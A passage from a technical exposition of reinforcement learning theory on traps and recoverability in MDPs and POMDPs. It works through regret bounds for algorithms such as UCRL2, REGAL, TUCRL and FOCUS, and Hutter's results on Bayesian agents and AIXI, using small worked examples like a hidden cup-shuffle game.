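The numerator is the probability of moving to s′ and seeing *o*. The denominator is the total probability of seeing *o*, so the new probabilities add up to 1. For example, worlds A and B from the warning-lamp example can serve as two hidden states that never change. If the agent starts with even odds and the lamp is right three times out of four, one red light raises the probability of world A to 0.75 and a second raises it to 0.9. A green light then returns it to 0.75.

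The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future, so one can treat a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. Yu and Bertsekas (2008), in *On Near Optimality of the Set of Finite-State Controllers*, describe this conversion as the usual basis for analysing POMDPs. However, the resulting "belief MDP" usually has infinitely many states, even when the POMDP has only two.

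### Reachable states and reachable beliefs

A condition meant to exclude traps could apply to the hidden states or to the beliefs, but by convention it usually applies to the hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) calls a POMDP communicating if its underlying MDP is communicating, and a weakly communicating POMDP is likewise one whose hidden MDP is weakly communicating. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, also applies the condition to the hidden states, but it uses "weakly communicating" for the stronger property that some policy leads from any state to any other in finite expected time. For finite MDPs, that is the definition of communicating.

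The convention suits Cifuentes's theorem about agents and their world models, where an agent's success depends on the hidden states it visits. In a finite communicating POMDP, an agent that acts at random eventually visits every hidden state, whatever it observes. Cifuentes notes that such an agent can achieve a goal without realising it. But an agent trying to collect rewards often has to know which hidden state it is in, and the convention does not guarantee that it can find out.

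### The hidden shuffle

Suppose a coin lies under one of two cups. The action "guess left" gives a reward of 1 if the coin is under the left cup and 0 otherwise, and "guess right" does the reverse. Neither guess moves the coin. The action "shuffle" gives no reward and puts the coin under each cup with probability 1/2. The agent gets the same signal at every step and never sees its rewards, but it knows the rules and that the coin starts under the left cup.

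The hidden MDP has two states, and a shuffle can lead from either to the other, so it is communicating. An agent that could see the coin would have an optimal gain of 1 from both states. The agent that cannot see it also earns 1 per step at first, by always guessing left. But after one shuffle, its belief is (1/2, 1/2). Each guess now earns 1/2 on average and gives the agent no information, and another shuffle leaves the belief unchanged, so the best achievable average has permanently fallen from 1 to 1/2. Under Kosoy's test, applied to beliefs instead of states, the shuffle leads into a trap, even though the agent can keep reaching both hidden states.

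Strengthening the condition on the hidden MDP does not help. Suppose every guess also moves the coin to the other cup after its reward is determined. Every policy then keeps visiting both states, so the hidden MDP is ergodic in the strict sense. An agent that knows where the coin started can still earn 1 per step by alternating its guesses, but a single shuffle still halves the achievable average.

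The two-world argument also applies here. Suppose that two of the three buttons in the original game are unlabelled, one being "guess left" and the other "shuffle", and that a light flashes after every shuffle. An agent that tries the wrong one loses 1 immediately and an average of at least 1/2 on every later step, so its regret over *T* steps is at least (T + 1)/2. Pressing the labelled button, "guess right", only wastes time while the coin is on the left. The same calculation as for worlds A and B gives an expected regret of at least (T + 1)/4 in one of the two possible worlds, or about 250,000 after a million steps. Both worlds have communicating hidden MDPs.

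*On the Approximate Solution of POMDP and the Near-Optimality of Finite-State Controllers* (Yu and Bertsekas, 2006) gives a similar example with four hidden states, where the agent's actions don't affect the transitions. The signal shows only whether the state is in {1, 3} or {2, 4}. In states 1 and 3 the agent must choose between two actions. One has cost 0 in state 1 and cost 1 in state 3, and the other has the opposite costs. An agent that knows it starts in state 1 can avoid all costs forever, but one that starts with even odds between states 1 and 3 incurs an average cost of at least 1/3 per step. No action is a trap here, because no action affects the state, but the agent never overcomes its initial uncertainty about the state.

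For finite MDPs, the classes in the previous section largely determine whether the starting point matters in the long run. Yu and Bertsekas describe the corresponding question for POMDPs as far more complex and not yet fully understood. They prove that if the optimal average is the same from every initial belief, policies that remember only a fixed number of recent steps can come arbitrarily close to it. The cup game has no such policies. In the version where guesses leave the coin in place, the agent's only valuable information is where the coin started, which never goes out of date.

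### When the agent can see its rewards

The cup game has no trap if the agent can see its rewards. After a shuffle, the agent guesses left. A reward of 1 means the coin is on the left, and a reward of 0 means it is on the right, so the agent knows where the coin is after one guess. It loses 1 on the shuffle and an average of 1/2 on the first guess, so its expected total loss is 1.5, however long it runs.

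The same is true of any finite POMDP with a communicating hidden MDP and visible rewards, for roughly the following reason. Let *s* be the hidden state from which an agent that knows it is there can get the highest long-run average reward, and let *g* be that average. An agent that has lost track of the state can act at random for a random length of time, which gives it at least some fixed chance of ending up in *s*. It then acts as if it knew it was in *s* and keeps a running average of its rewards. No policy can average more than *g* from any belief, so a policy that averages *g* from *s* cannot do so by mixing better outcomes with worse ones. If the agent really is in *s*, its running average will therefore probably settle near *g*. If the average falls clearly short, the agent acts at random again and makes another attempt. Eventually an attempt succeeds, and the reward lost on the failures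 does not affect the long-run average. The agent can only run this check if it sees its rewards, and in the original cup game it does not.

Published statements of the condition are not always clear about this. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (Russo, Metelli and Restelli, 2025) states that the optimal average does not depend on the initial belief if the underlying MDP is weakly communicating. The claim holds in that paper's model because the reward is a function of the observation, so the agent can see it. *Online Learning for Unknown Partially Observable MDPs* (2021) gives the same condition, "when the MDP is weakly communicating", for agents that cannot observe their costs. If "the MDP" there means the hidden one, the cup game is a counterexample, and the condition would have to be about beliefs instead.

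*Real-time Tracking in a Status Update System with an Imperfect Feedback Channel* (2024) proves that, in its model of a sender with an unreliable feedback channel, the agent can get from any belief to any other, and concludes that the optimal value is the same from every start. The cup game with hidden rewards lacks this property because the agent cannot get from the belief (1/2, 1/2) back to certainty.

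No general procedure can find traps by calculating the value of each belief. Asadi and colleagues cite a theorem by Madani and co-authors that no algorithm can compute, or even approximate, the best long-run average reward of an arbitrary POMDP, although this calculation is routine for an MDP. Progress has come from special classes. In *Ergodic Unobservable MDPs*, Chatterjee, Lurie and colleagues (2024) define a class of problems without observations in which an algorithm can approximate the value, but none can compute it exactly.

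Asadi and colleagues study "revealing" POMDPs, a class more relevant to traps, in which every step has some chance of showing the agent the exact state. Suppose that at each step of the cup game, even with hidden rewards, the agent has a 1 per cent chance of seeing the coin. After a shuffle it makes 99 blind guesses on average before it sees the coin, so the shuffle reduces its total reward by about 50 and is no longer a trap. They prove more generally that if the agent can stay for ever within a region where it can get from any revealed state to any other, the best average reward it can secure there does not depend on its initial belief, because it can wait until the state is revealed and then go where it needs to.

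A revealing POMDP can still contain ordinary traps. The machine that stops for good is an example, since its state is always visible. Asadi and colleagues call a POMDP "nonergodic" if its best long-run average depends on the initial belief, which gives "ergodic" another meaning.

### Returning to a known situation without seeing the state

Unlike the agent that tested whether it was in *s*, a learner does not already know the POMDP. To compare two policies fairly, it should start both from the same situation, but it cannot see what situation it is in. It also cannot rely on an estimated model to track its belief, because small errors might build up until the belief is worthless. Russo and colleagues control these errors by assuming that every action can lead from any hidden state to any other in a single step, which is a much stronger assumption than weak communication.

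In *Reinforcement Learning in POMDPs Without Resets* (2005), Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour show how an agent can learn in an unknown POMDP from one uninterrupted run, with no resets and no simulator. They assume only that the POMDP is connected, meaning that its hidden MDP is communicating, and the agent observes its rewards in their model.

The main tool is a homing strategy, which brings the agent back to roughly the same belief wherever it starts. For each initial belief, consider the agent's belief after *k* actions of the strategy, averaged over everything it might have seen on the way. The strategy is an (ε, *k*)-approximate reset if, for any two initial beliefs, these averages differ by at most ε, summing the absolute differences over all the hidden states. Repeating the strategy ℓ times reduces the error to at most ε^ℓ, so ten repetitions turn an error of 1/2 into less than 0.001.

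Such a strategy always exists in a connected POMDP, because acting at random is one. The only complication is that the environment may be periodic. For example, if the coin changes cups at every step, its position after exactly 100 steps still depends entirely on where it began. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore add imaginary "stay" actions to the random choices. When the strategy selects one, the agent skips it and draws again, which makes the number of real steps random and removes the periodicity.

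In the cup game, a shuffle is a perfect homing strategy because it turns every belief into (1/2, 1/2) in one step. This makes the shuffle a trap when rewards are hidden, but when they are visible it gives a learner a fixed starting point for its experiments. Homing discards what the agent knows about the current state so that every trial starts from the same belief.

The simplest algorithm in the paper works in phases. In phase *t*, the agent tries every *t*-step policy many times, homing after each trial. It then picks the policy with the highest average reward and alternates between running it for *t* steps and homing. It does this for roughly *t* times as long as all its past activity and its next round of experiments combined, so experiments take up a shrinking share of its time. The share spent on homing shrinks too. If one run of the homing strategy takes 20 steps and halves the error,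 then reducing the error to 1/*t* after each *t*-step run takes about 200 steps when *t* is 1,000 and about 400 when *t* is a million.

Even-Dar and colleagues prove that the agent's average reward converges to the optimal average with probability 1. However, the algorithm is too slow to be practical. With two actions and two possible observations, it already has about 2.1 billion five-step policies to try. A second algorithm instead estimates how likely each observation is after each short history. The number of steps it needs grows exponentially with the time the best policy takes to get close to its long-run average reward, but depends on the number of hidden states only through the homing time.

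### Recoverability

Some environments have no useful description in terms of states. In the most general model, the probabilities of the next observation and reward may depend on the entire history, and no history ever occurs twice. It is then pointless to ask whether the agent can return to an earlier state. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, ask instead whether it can return to an equally good position. An environment is recoverable if

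sup over π of | E^π\*[V\*(h)] − E^π[V\*(h)] | → 0 as t → ∞

Here *h* is the history before step *t*, and V\*(*h*) is the best discounted value from that point on, divided by the total weight of the remaining rewards so that it lies between 0 and 1. The first expectation is over the histories that the optimal policy π\* produces, and the second is over those that some other policy π produces. The supremum ("sup") picks out the policy π with the largest gap. The condition compares an agent that has acted optimally from the start with one that has behaved as badly as possible for *t* − 1 steps and then begins to act optimally. The difference between their expected values from step *t* on must go to zero as *t* grows.

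The machine that stops for good fails this condition because an agent that presses *b* at the first step has value 0 at every later time, while the optimal agent has value 1. If *b* instead leads to a second mode with the same reward, the environment satisfies the condition, even though the agent can never return to the first mode. Because the condition uses the absolute value of the difference, an environment is also not recoverable if a short-sighted optimal policy wrecks the machine for a quick reward while a more careful policy keeps it running.

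Strict ergodicity is much stronger than recoverability, because it requires the agent to keep returning to every state whatever policy it follows. Recoverability allows a policy to get stuck for as long as the agent follows it, provided that the optimal policy can recover afterwards. Leike and colleagues use recoverability to derive sublinear regret from asymptotic optimality.

They also remark that every finite weakly communicating POMDP is recoverable if the agent's effective horizon grows without limit. The effective horizon is the number of steps needed to cover all but a small fraction ε of the remaining discount weight. Neither the paper nor *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, which repeats the remark, proves it. The remark is very plausible because rewards are visible in their model. The best long-run average is then the same from every belief, by the argument about the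 agent that tests whether it is in *s*, and the discounted value approaches that average as the horizon grows. The remark would be false with hidden rewards. In the original cup game, the value is 1/2 for an agent that has shuffled and 1 for an agent that has not, whatever the horizon.

Geometric discounting uses a fixed factor γ, so the effective horizon does not grow. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 per cent, it is always 44 steps. If the agent in the cup game with visible rewards follows the bad policy, which shuffles at every step, and switches to the optimal policy at step *t*, it loses 1/2 on average on its next guess and nothing afterwards. The next step carries a fraction 1 − γ of the remaining weight, so the gap in value is (1 − γ)/2 = 0.05 for every *t*.

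Leike and colleagues suggest the weights e^(−√t)/√t, for which the horizon does grow. At ε = 1 per cent it is about 110 steps at *t* = 100 and about 9,200 at *t* = 1,000,000. The same half-reward mistake then counts for less and less:

| Step at which the agent starts to act optimally | Gap with γ = 0.9 | Gap with weights e^(−√t)/√t |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
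| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.00025 |

Slower recovery makes the gap larger. In the two-room example, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.9, and the door opens on one attempt in ten. An agent that has stayed in the worse room is 0.37 behind when γ = 0.9 and 0.06 behind when γ = 0.99, no matter how late it starts trying the door.

Leike and colleagues' claim that weakly communicating POMDPs are not recoverable under geometric discounting is too broad. Their example of a two-armed bandit, a choice between two slot machines whose odds never change, is a weakly communicating MDP with one state. It is recoverable under any discount because no pull affects later ones. Recoverability fails when recovery takes time and the agent's horizon stays fixed. In the cup game, the resulting gap of (1 − γ)/2 vanishes as γ approaches 1, so this failure does not indicate a trap in Kosoy's sense. Recoverability therefore depends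 on both the environment and the discount function, and the cup game can be recoverable under one discount function but not another.

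## The case for assuming that mistakes can be undone

Theorists assume that an environment has no traps, usually without believing this of the real world, because they want a guarantee for an agent that knows only which states and actions exist. The two-world argument rules out such a guarantee if the environment may contain traps. The argument need not apply to an agent with good prior beliefs or a reliable helper, but the guarantee then depends on those beliefs or that helper. If every mistake can be undone, the agent does not need to know in advance which actions are mistakes or how to undo them.

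Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) argue in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* that a learner that explores may land in a bad part of the environment and then need up to *D* steps on average to get back to a good part, where *D* is the diameter. They conclude that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for interesting regret bounds. They also consider it a much more natural assumption than strict ergodicity, which earlier results required. The assumption is realistic for some tasks. For example, a video game that restarts after every loss lets the player recover from any mistake.

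Bartlett and Tewari also allow starting states that the agent eventually leaves for good, whatever it does. They call the resulting class, weakly communicating MDPs, "the most general subclass". It is the most general of the four classes they list, but their own example of an MDP where the agent can move to a better state and never return falls outside all four, even though it has no trap. Whether a guarantee could also cover that example depends on which properties of the MDP the proofs use.

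### How an optimistic learner works

The algorithm of Jaksch and colleagues, UCRL2, follows a principle called optimism in the face of uncertainty. It works in episodes. At the start of each episode, the agent

1. calculates the average reward of each action in each state, and how often each next state followed;
2. puts a margin of error around these estimates, which shrinks roughly as 1/√N after *N* tries, and counts every MDP within the margins as plausible;
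3. finds a policy that achieves nearly the highest long-run average reward possible in any plausible MDP;
4. follows this policy until it has taken some action in some state as often in this episode as in all earlier ones combined.

The margin around an untried action is wide enough that the action could plausibly give the maximum reward and lead to the best state, so the agent tries it. If the action turns out to be bad, the margin shrinks and the agent chooses it less often.

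This is a good way to learn only if the agent can recover from the attempt. Suppose the machine has a safe button *c*, which gives a reward of 0.5, and an untried button *d*, which might permanently reduce the reward to 0. Once the agent is confident that *c* gives less than the maximum reward of 1, it presses *d* at the start of the next episode, if it has not already done so. If *d* does reduce the reward to 0, the agent then loses 0.5 per step forever compared with pressing *c*.

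### Where the proof needs a way back

The proof first replaces the unknown optimal average reward with the average reward the agent forecasts. With high probability the true MDP is among the plausible ones, so this forecast is at least the true optimal average, apart from a small error in the search. The regret in an episode is therefore at most the gap between the forecast and the rewards the agent actually gets.

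The forecast can be too high because the agent overestimates a reward or misjudges where an action leads. Overestimating a reward loses the agent no more reward per step than the margin around that reward. The loss from misjudging where an action leads also depends on how much the states differ in value. If the agent thinks an action reaches a good state with probability 0.3 and the true figure is 0.2, it overestimates the action by 0.1 times the difference in value between the good state and the state the action otherwise leads to.

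The proof therefore needs a limit on how much the values of two states can differ, and this is where it needs a way back. Let u(s) be the most reward that the agent could collect in *i* steps from state *s*, under the most favourable plausible model. Jaksch and colleagues show that, for every *i*,

max u(s) − min u(s) ≤ D

No state can be better than another by more than *D*. An agent in the worse state can reach the better one in at most *D* steps on average and then follow the best plan from there. On average, it misses at most *D* steps of that plan, each worth at most 1. But in the machine that stops for good, the true *i*-step values are *i* and 0, so the difference grows without limit.

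The rest is addition. If an error costs 1/√N on the *N*th try of an action, then *n* tries cost at most 2√n in total. With *S* states and *A* actions in each, there are SA state–action pairs to learn about, and the total over *T* steps is largest when the agent divides its time equally between them, which gives 2√(SAT). The margin for transitions contributes another factor of √S, because the agent has to estimate a probability for every possible next state, and the difference in values contributes the factor *D*. The product is of order DS√(AT). The exact theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

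regret after *T* steps ≤ 34 × D × S × √(A × T × log(T/δ))

where δ is a chance of failure that the user chooses. The agent does not need to know *D*.

Jaksch and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any learning algorithm, any *S* and *A* of at least 10, and sufficiently large *D* and *T*, there is an MDP with these parameters in which the expected regret is at least 0.015 × √(DSAT). This lower bound on worst-case regret grows as recovery takes longer, whichever algorithm is used.

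The upper bound is sublinear, but it becomes useful only after many steps. The two rooms with a sticking door have *S* = 2, *A* = 2 and *D* = 10. With δ = 0.05, the bound is larger than *T* until about step 18 million. An agent can lose at most 1 per step, so the bound is uninformative until then. After a trillion steps, it limits the average loss to about 0.005 per step.

### Mixing time, diameter and bias span

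In an ergodic MDP, the agent eventually recovers from a mistake whatever policy it follows. Under weaker assumptions, recovery depends more on the actions it chooses. Regret bounds for ergodic MDPs depend on how long recovery takes under the worst policy. They usually express this through a mixing time, roughly the time a policy needs to settle into its long-run behaviour, and a hitting time, the expected time to reach a given state. One of the ergodic bounds that Boone and Zhang list grows with the mixing time multiplied by the square root of the hitting time.

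These quantities are useless in the two-room example because an agent can stay where it is forever. The diameter is still finite there, but adding a harmless hallway makes it infinite.

The bias span measures lost reward instead of time. A state's bias is the total reward beyond the long-run average that an optimal agent collects if it starts there, and the span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. In the two rooms the span is 7, the average reward lost on the way to the better room. Bartlett and Tewari prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the span is at most the "one-way diameter", the longest expected time to reach the state with the highest bias. The agent must therefore be able to reach that state, but it need not be able to return from it.

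| Environment | Longest expected trip, worst policy | Diameter | Bias span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced mixing, rewards 1 and 0 | 10 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Two rooms, rewards 0.2 and 0.9 | infinite | 10 | 7 |
| The same with an unpaid hallway into the worse room | infinite | infinite | 7.9 |
| One-way door with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.01 | infinite | infinite | 10 |
| Machine that stops for good | infinite | infinite | 0 |

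The bias span measures the reward lost during recovery only if the optimal gain is the same from every state. The last row shows a case where the gain differs. Each state of the broken machine yields exactly its own long-run average reward from the first step, so both have zero bias, and the whole loss is a difference in gain.

### REGAL and the most general class

In its third step, UCRL2 chooses the plausible MDP with the highest average reward. Bartlett and Tewari's algorithm, REGAL, first subtracts a penalty proportional to each MDP's bias span, so the agent does not pursue a high average reward that is very hard to reach. The best penalty depends on how often the agent will visit each state during the coming episode, which the agent cannot know. A second version, REGAL.C, considers only plausible MDPs with a span of at most *H*, a number the user supplies. If the true span is no larger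 than *H*, the regret is of order HS√(AT).

The proof for REGAL.C resembles the one for UCRL2, but it uses *H* directly to limit the difference in values, without considering how the agent gets from one state to another. It needs a span of at most *H* and a single optimal gain, so that the optimality equation holds with one average for all states. If the search includes every plausible MDP with these two properties, the same argument covers the one-way door. Weak communication is therefore a stronger condition than the guarantee requires, but, as Tsitsiklis pointed out, it can be checked without calculating the gain.

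REGAL.C also requires *H* as an input, which is a form of prior knowledge. Bartlett and Tewari proposed a third version, REGAL.D, to remove this requirement. The agent guesses that an episode will last 2 steps, then 4, then 8, and so on, and sets the penalty according to the current guess. The stated regret was only a factor of √S worse. In *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018), Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric reported a sign error in the proof.

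The penalty has to cancel the cost of estimation errors. For a stretch of ℓ steps under a guess of *L* steps, the proof needs

c√ℓ − (c/√L) × ℓ ≤ 0

where *c* is a positive constant. The two terms cancel if the guess is exactly right. But a stretch can end early, and the proof replaced ℓ with the larger number *L* in both terms, although this makes the second term more negative. With a guess of 1,024 steps and an actual length of 256, the expression is 16*c* − 8*c* = 8*c*. This remainder multiplies the span of the agent's optimistic model, which nothing in REGAL.D keeps small. Fruit and colleagues tried to repair the proof and failed. The error does not affect REGAL.C.

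They raise a similar objection to posterior sampling, in which the agent draws an MDP at random from its current beliefs and acts on it. Some published bounds for such methods grow with the largest bias span that the prior allows. Suppose an MDP has two states with rewards 0 and 1, and the agent moves from one to the other with probability θ at each step. The bias span is 1/(2θ), so if the prior includes every positive θ, the span has no upper limit and the bound guarantees nothing.

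### States that do not exist in practice

UCRL2 can fail even without a trap if the listed state space includes states that can't be reached. Designers often build a state space by combining every value of one variable with every value of another, which produces impossible combinations. Fruit and colleagues cite a standard taxi simulation in which 100 of the 500 listed states are unreachable.

The problem appears if the list for the two-room environment includes a third room that no door leads to. The agent has never seen this room, so a plausible model can give it a reward of 1 per step forever. However often an action has failed to lead there, the margin of error still leaves a small positive probability that it might. A finite wait doesn't affect a long-run average, so even a one-in-a-million chance per step of reaching the room makes the policy's predicted average reward 1, which is higher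 than the 0.9 that is really available. The agent therefore keeps looking for the third room. In the taxi simulation, UCRL's regret grew linearly.

Ignoring unvisited states would not work either, because the agent might never discover a good room that it could reach. At step *t*, TUCRL, the algorithm of Fruit and colleagues, treats a transition to an unvisited state as impossible if the agent has already tried that action from the same starting state more than about √(t/SA) times. With three states and two actions, the limit is 10 tries at step 600 and 100 tries at step 60,000. Because the limit rises, the agent sometimes treats such a transition as possible again, and each time it may explore fruitlessly for an episode.

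TUCRL's regret is of order D′√(ΓS′AT), plus a term of order D′²S³A for an early phase in which regret may grow linearly. Here D′ and S′ are the diameter and number of states of the part of the environment the agent can move around in, and Γ is the largest number of next states that any action has there. The algorithm needs no bound on the bias span. In the taxi simulation, TUCRL learned with the unreachable states present and performed much like UCRL did once Fruit and colleagues had removed those states.

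The periodic searches make TUCRL's regret grow as √*T* even in an easy environment, where UCRL2's eventually grows only as log *T* if there are no unreachable states. Fruit and colleagues prove that an agent that does not know whether a better state is reachable must either keep losing reward to searches or risk an exponentially long delay in finding it. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives none but has a probability ε of leading to a state where the agent can get a reward of 1 per step. If ε is zero, each attempt to reach that state loses 0.5. An agent whose regret is logarithmic in that case can make only about log *T* attempts in *T* steps. If ε is instead 1/50, the same agent needs about 50 attempts and may not finish them until around step e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹. Its regret grows linearly until then.

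Fruit and colleagues describe TUCRL as suitable for any finite MDP, including multichain ones, but they also assume that the agent can return to its starting state from every state it can reach. TUCRL can therefore handle unreachable states, including traps, but not traps that the agent can enter. The machine that stops for good violates the assumption, because the agent starts in the running state and can reach the stopped one. The assumption also excludes a start in a harmless hallway that the agent can't re-enter, a case they leave open.

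### Reaching the lower bound

For a given bias span sp, the best possible worst-case regret is of order √(sp × SAT), ignoring logarithms. According to Boone and Zhang, the only earlier algorithm to achieve this rate needed to know the span and could not be run efficiently. Their algorithm, PMEVI-DT, achieves the rate efficiently without knowing the span, and it covers all weakly communicating MDPs.

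The algorithm uses the agent's trajectory to estimate how much better one state is than another. When it searches for the best plausible MDP, it rules out those whose biases are incompatible with these estimates. It also uses the estimates to narrow the margin of error for transition probabilities. This reduces the optimism that added a factor of √S to UCRL2's regret bound.

The rate applies only once *T* is above a threshold, which Zamir, Zurek and Chen (2026) calculate as sp¹⁰S⁴⁰A²⁰ in *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs*. For the two rooms this is about 3 × 10²⁶ steps. Their own algorithm, FOCUS, lowers the threshold to sp²S³A, or 784 steps for the two rooms. Both thresholds leave out constants and logarithms.

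FOCUS plans with discounted rewards and a discount factor γ very close to 1. The agent caps each state's estimated value at *H* above the lowest estimate, in effect assuming that recovering from a bad state loses at most *H* in reward. If it does not know the span, it lets *H* grow with √T.

The proof isolates the trap-free assumption in a single term. Zamir and colleagues first bound a different kind of regret, which compares the agent at each step with the best it could do from its current state. This part holds in every finite MDP, with or without traps. To convert the result into ordinary regret, they add

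(1 − γ) × T × (largest difference in unscaled discounted value between two states)

With γ = 1 − 1/T, the factors in front cancel, leaving only the difference in value. In a weakly communicating MDP, this difference is at most twice the bias span. For the machine that stops permanently, it is *T*, so the bound is useless.

Even if an agent can undo everything, it earns less when it doesn't know how much reward it would lose while recovering. Zamir and colleagues compare two communicating MDPs that differ only in what happens in a second state, which takes *B* attempts on average to reach. In one, the agent can stay there and earn 1 per step. In the other, it has to return at once to the first state, where it can earn 0.5. To do well in the first MDP, an agent must spend about *B* attempts reaching the second state, which are wasted in the second MDP. If it knew that the span was at most 0.5,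 it could skip them. They use this example to prove that without such knowledge the regret bound must contain an additional term of order sp²SA, whereas with it an additional term of order sp × S²A is enough. For a span of 100 with two states and two actions, these terms are 40,000 and 800.

A second lower bound applies whether or not the agent knows the span. For any algorithm, there is an MDP with *S* states, *A* actions and diameter at most *D* in which the expected regret is at least *T*/4 for every *T* up to *DSA*/32. With 100 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 1,000, an agent may lose a quarter of a point per step on average for the first 31,250 steps.

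### What the newest results add

The √T bounds describe the hardest MDP for each *T*. In a fixed MDP, regret can grow much more slowly. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* shows that every algorithm that does reasonably well in all environments must have regret of at least about K × log *T*, where the constant *K* depends on the MDP. Boone (2025), in *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes*, gives an algorithm that matches this bound, including the constant *K*, in every communicating MDP.

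*K* measures the least reward an agent must give up to rule out "confusing" MDPs, which match the true one wherever an optimal agent would keep going but have different optimal policies. The agent loses almost no reward by gathering information about the best regions, but it has to visit them to do so. If both rooms gave a reward of 0.9, for example, it could not settle in one of them and would have to keep visiting both more often than log *T* times. Boone also shows that *K* can jump after a tiny change in the MDP, so the agent cannot simply calculate it from its estimates. This approach depends on a limit to how much reward the agent can lose by running a test. In worlds A and B, the one test that would rule out the wrong world can lose the agent all the remaining reward.

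*Learning in Markovian bandits with non-observable states and constrained decision epochs* (2026) considers slot machines with hidden internal states. If the algorithm must handle all such problems, its regret has to grow faster than log *T*, but here too, knowing a bound on the bias span makes logarithmic regret possible.

*Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (Lee, Ryu and Aggarwal, 2026) bounds how much experience an agent needs to find a policy whose average reward is within ε of optimal. It gives the first such guarantee for weakly communicating MDPs from one uninterrupted run, without extra conditions on how the agent gathers data. The number of steps grows as 1/ε². The agent first acts at random for long enough to leave any transient states, and then notes which states it keeps visiting. Starting at random is safe only because no action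 can cause permanent harm. The version that needs no prior knowledge covers only communicating MDPs.

The assumption also underlies work on safety constraints. In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) study agents that must maximise one average while keeping another above a threshold. Planning in unichain MDPs reduces to a linear program, which is standard and easy to solve, but this reduction fails in weakly communicating MDPs because the set of long-run behaviours available to the agent can have gaps. They show that these gaps do not change the optimal value, and they reduce the bounds on regret and total constraint violation from order T^(3/4) to T^(2/3). They leave the multichain case open.

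Ignoring constants and logarithms, a total violation of order T^(2/3) would be about 10,000 after a million steps. The average violation per step still tends to zero, and a surplus at one step offsets a shortfall at another in the total. Measuring safety by this total is sensible if the agent can repair any harm it does.

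## Theorems about agents that rely on the assumption

The regret bounds so far are about particular algorithms. Other theorems cover broad classes of agents, such as ideal Bayesian reasoners or any agent that can achieve a wide range of goals. Many of these also assume that the agent can always return to earlier states. For some, the assumption is only a convenient way to supply examples, while others are false without it.

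### Bayesian agents that learn to be optimal

Marcus Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* considers an agent that knows its environment belongs to a finite or countable set of environments, which need not be MDPs, but doesn't know which one it is in. The agent gives each environment ν a positive prior weight w(ν) and follows the Bayes-optimal policy, which maximises the weighted average of expected reward across the set. A policy is *self-optimising* for the set if, in every environment in the set, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average for that environment as the agent's lifetime grows.

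Hutter proves that if any policy is self-optimising for the set, the Bayes-optimal policy is too. Suppose some policy loses at most Δ over the agent's lifetime in every member, compared with the best policy for that member. The Bayes-optimal policy has the highest weighted average reward, so its weighted average loss is also at most Δ. Its loss in the true environment μ is one term of that average, and no term is negative. Therefore

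loss of the Bayes-optimal policy in μ ≤ Δ / w(μ)

If Δ is 10 and the agent gave the true environment a weight of 1/100, it loses at most 1,000. The weight does not depend on the agent's lifetime, so if Δ grows more slowly than the lifetime, the loss does too.

This argument does not assume that the environment is free of traps. In the two worlds with the unreliable warning lamp, an agent that first watches the lamp loses less than 112 over a million steps. A Bayesian agent that initially considers the two worlds equally likely therefore loses less than 224, even though each world has a button that permanently stops the machine.

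Hutter uses communicating MDPs, which he calls ergodic, as an example of a set for which a self-optimising policy exists. In these MDPs, every state can be reached from every other. For a lifetime of *m* steps, the agent acts at random for about m^(2/3) steps, estimates the transition probabilities, and then follows the policy that would be best if the estimates were exact. With *m* = 1,000,000, the random phase takes 10,000 steps, or 1 per cent of the agent's life, and leaves errors of the order of 1/√10,000, which is also 1 per cent. The share of life spent acting at random and the estimation errors both shrink as m^(−1/3). Random actions visit every state often enough in a communicating MDP, but they would almost certainly wreck the machine that can stop for good.

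The argument above needs a lifetime fixed in advance. Hutter also proves a version with discounting, in which the agent must be able to learn for a while at any point in its life without losing much of the remaining value. This version works if the agent's effective horizon keeps growing. With weights of 1/k², for example, about half of the remaining weight at step *k* lies in the next *k* steps, so a random phase of fixed length takes up a shrinking share of it. This version fails with geometric discounting, even in environments without traps, because the effective horizon stays fixed.

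### Why the theorem does not cover AIXI

Hutter's best-known agent, AIXI, is the Bayes-optimal agent for the set of all computable environments, which is roughly the largest set one could hope to handle. Its prior gives more weight to environments that a shorter program can describe. His *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) uses the Heaven and Hell example to show that no policy is self-optimising for this set. The theorem assumes that a self-optimising policy exists, so it implies nothing about AIXI.

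Hutter replies that one cannot blame an agent for failing at tasks that no policy can solve. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists smaller classes of environments that admit self-optimising policies, including bandits, repeated games, certain POMDPs and prediction problems. In a prediction problem, the agent's guesses do not affect the sequence, so a wrong guess can't do lasting damage.

This reply is fair, but it does not show that AIXI would do well if its actual environment belonged to one of these classes. For each class on the list, the theorem covers an agent whose prior contains only environments in that class, whereas AIXI's prior always includes worlds with traps. An agent can fail in a trap-free world because it believes there may be traps. Suppose the agent with the safe button and the untried one gives the bad world a probability of 60 per cent. It then values the untried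 button at 0.4 per step, less than the 0.5 from the safe one, so it never presses the untried button, even if that button is in fact good and the agent could have switched back afterwards.

Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), construct priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) treats AIXI's optimality as dependent on the choice of prior, and cites their "dogmatic" prior, under which any departure from a chosen policy risks zero reward forever.

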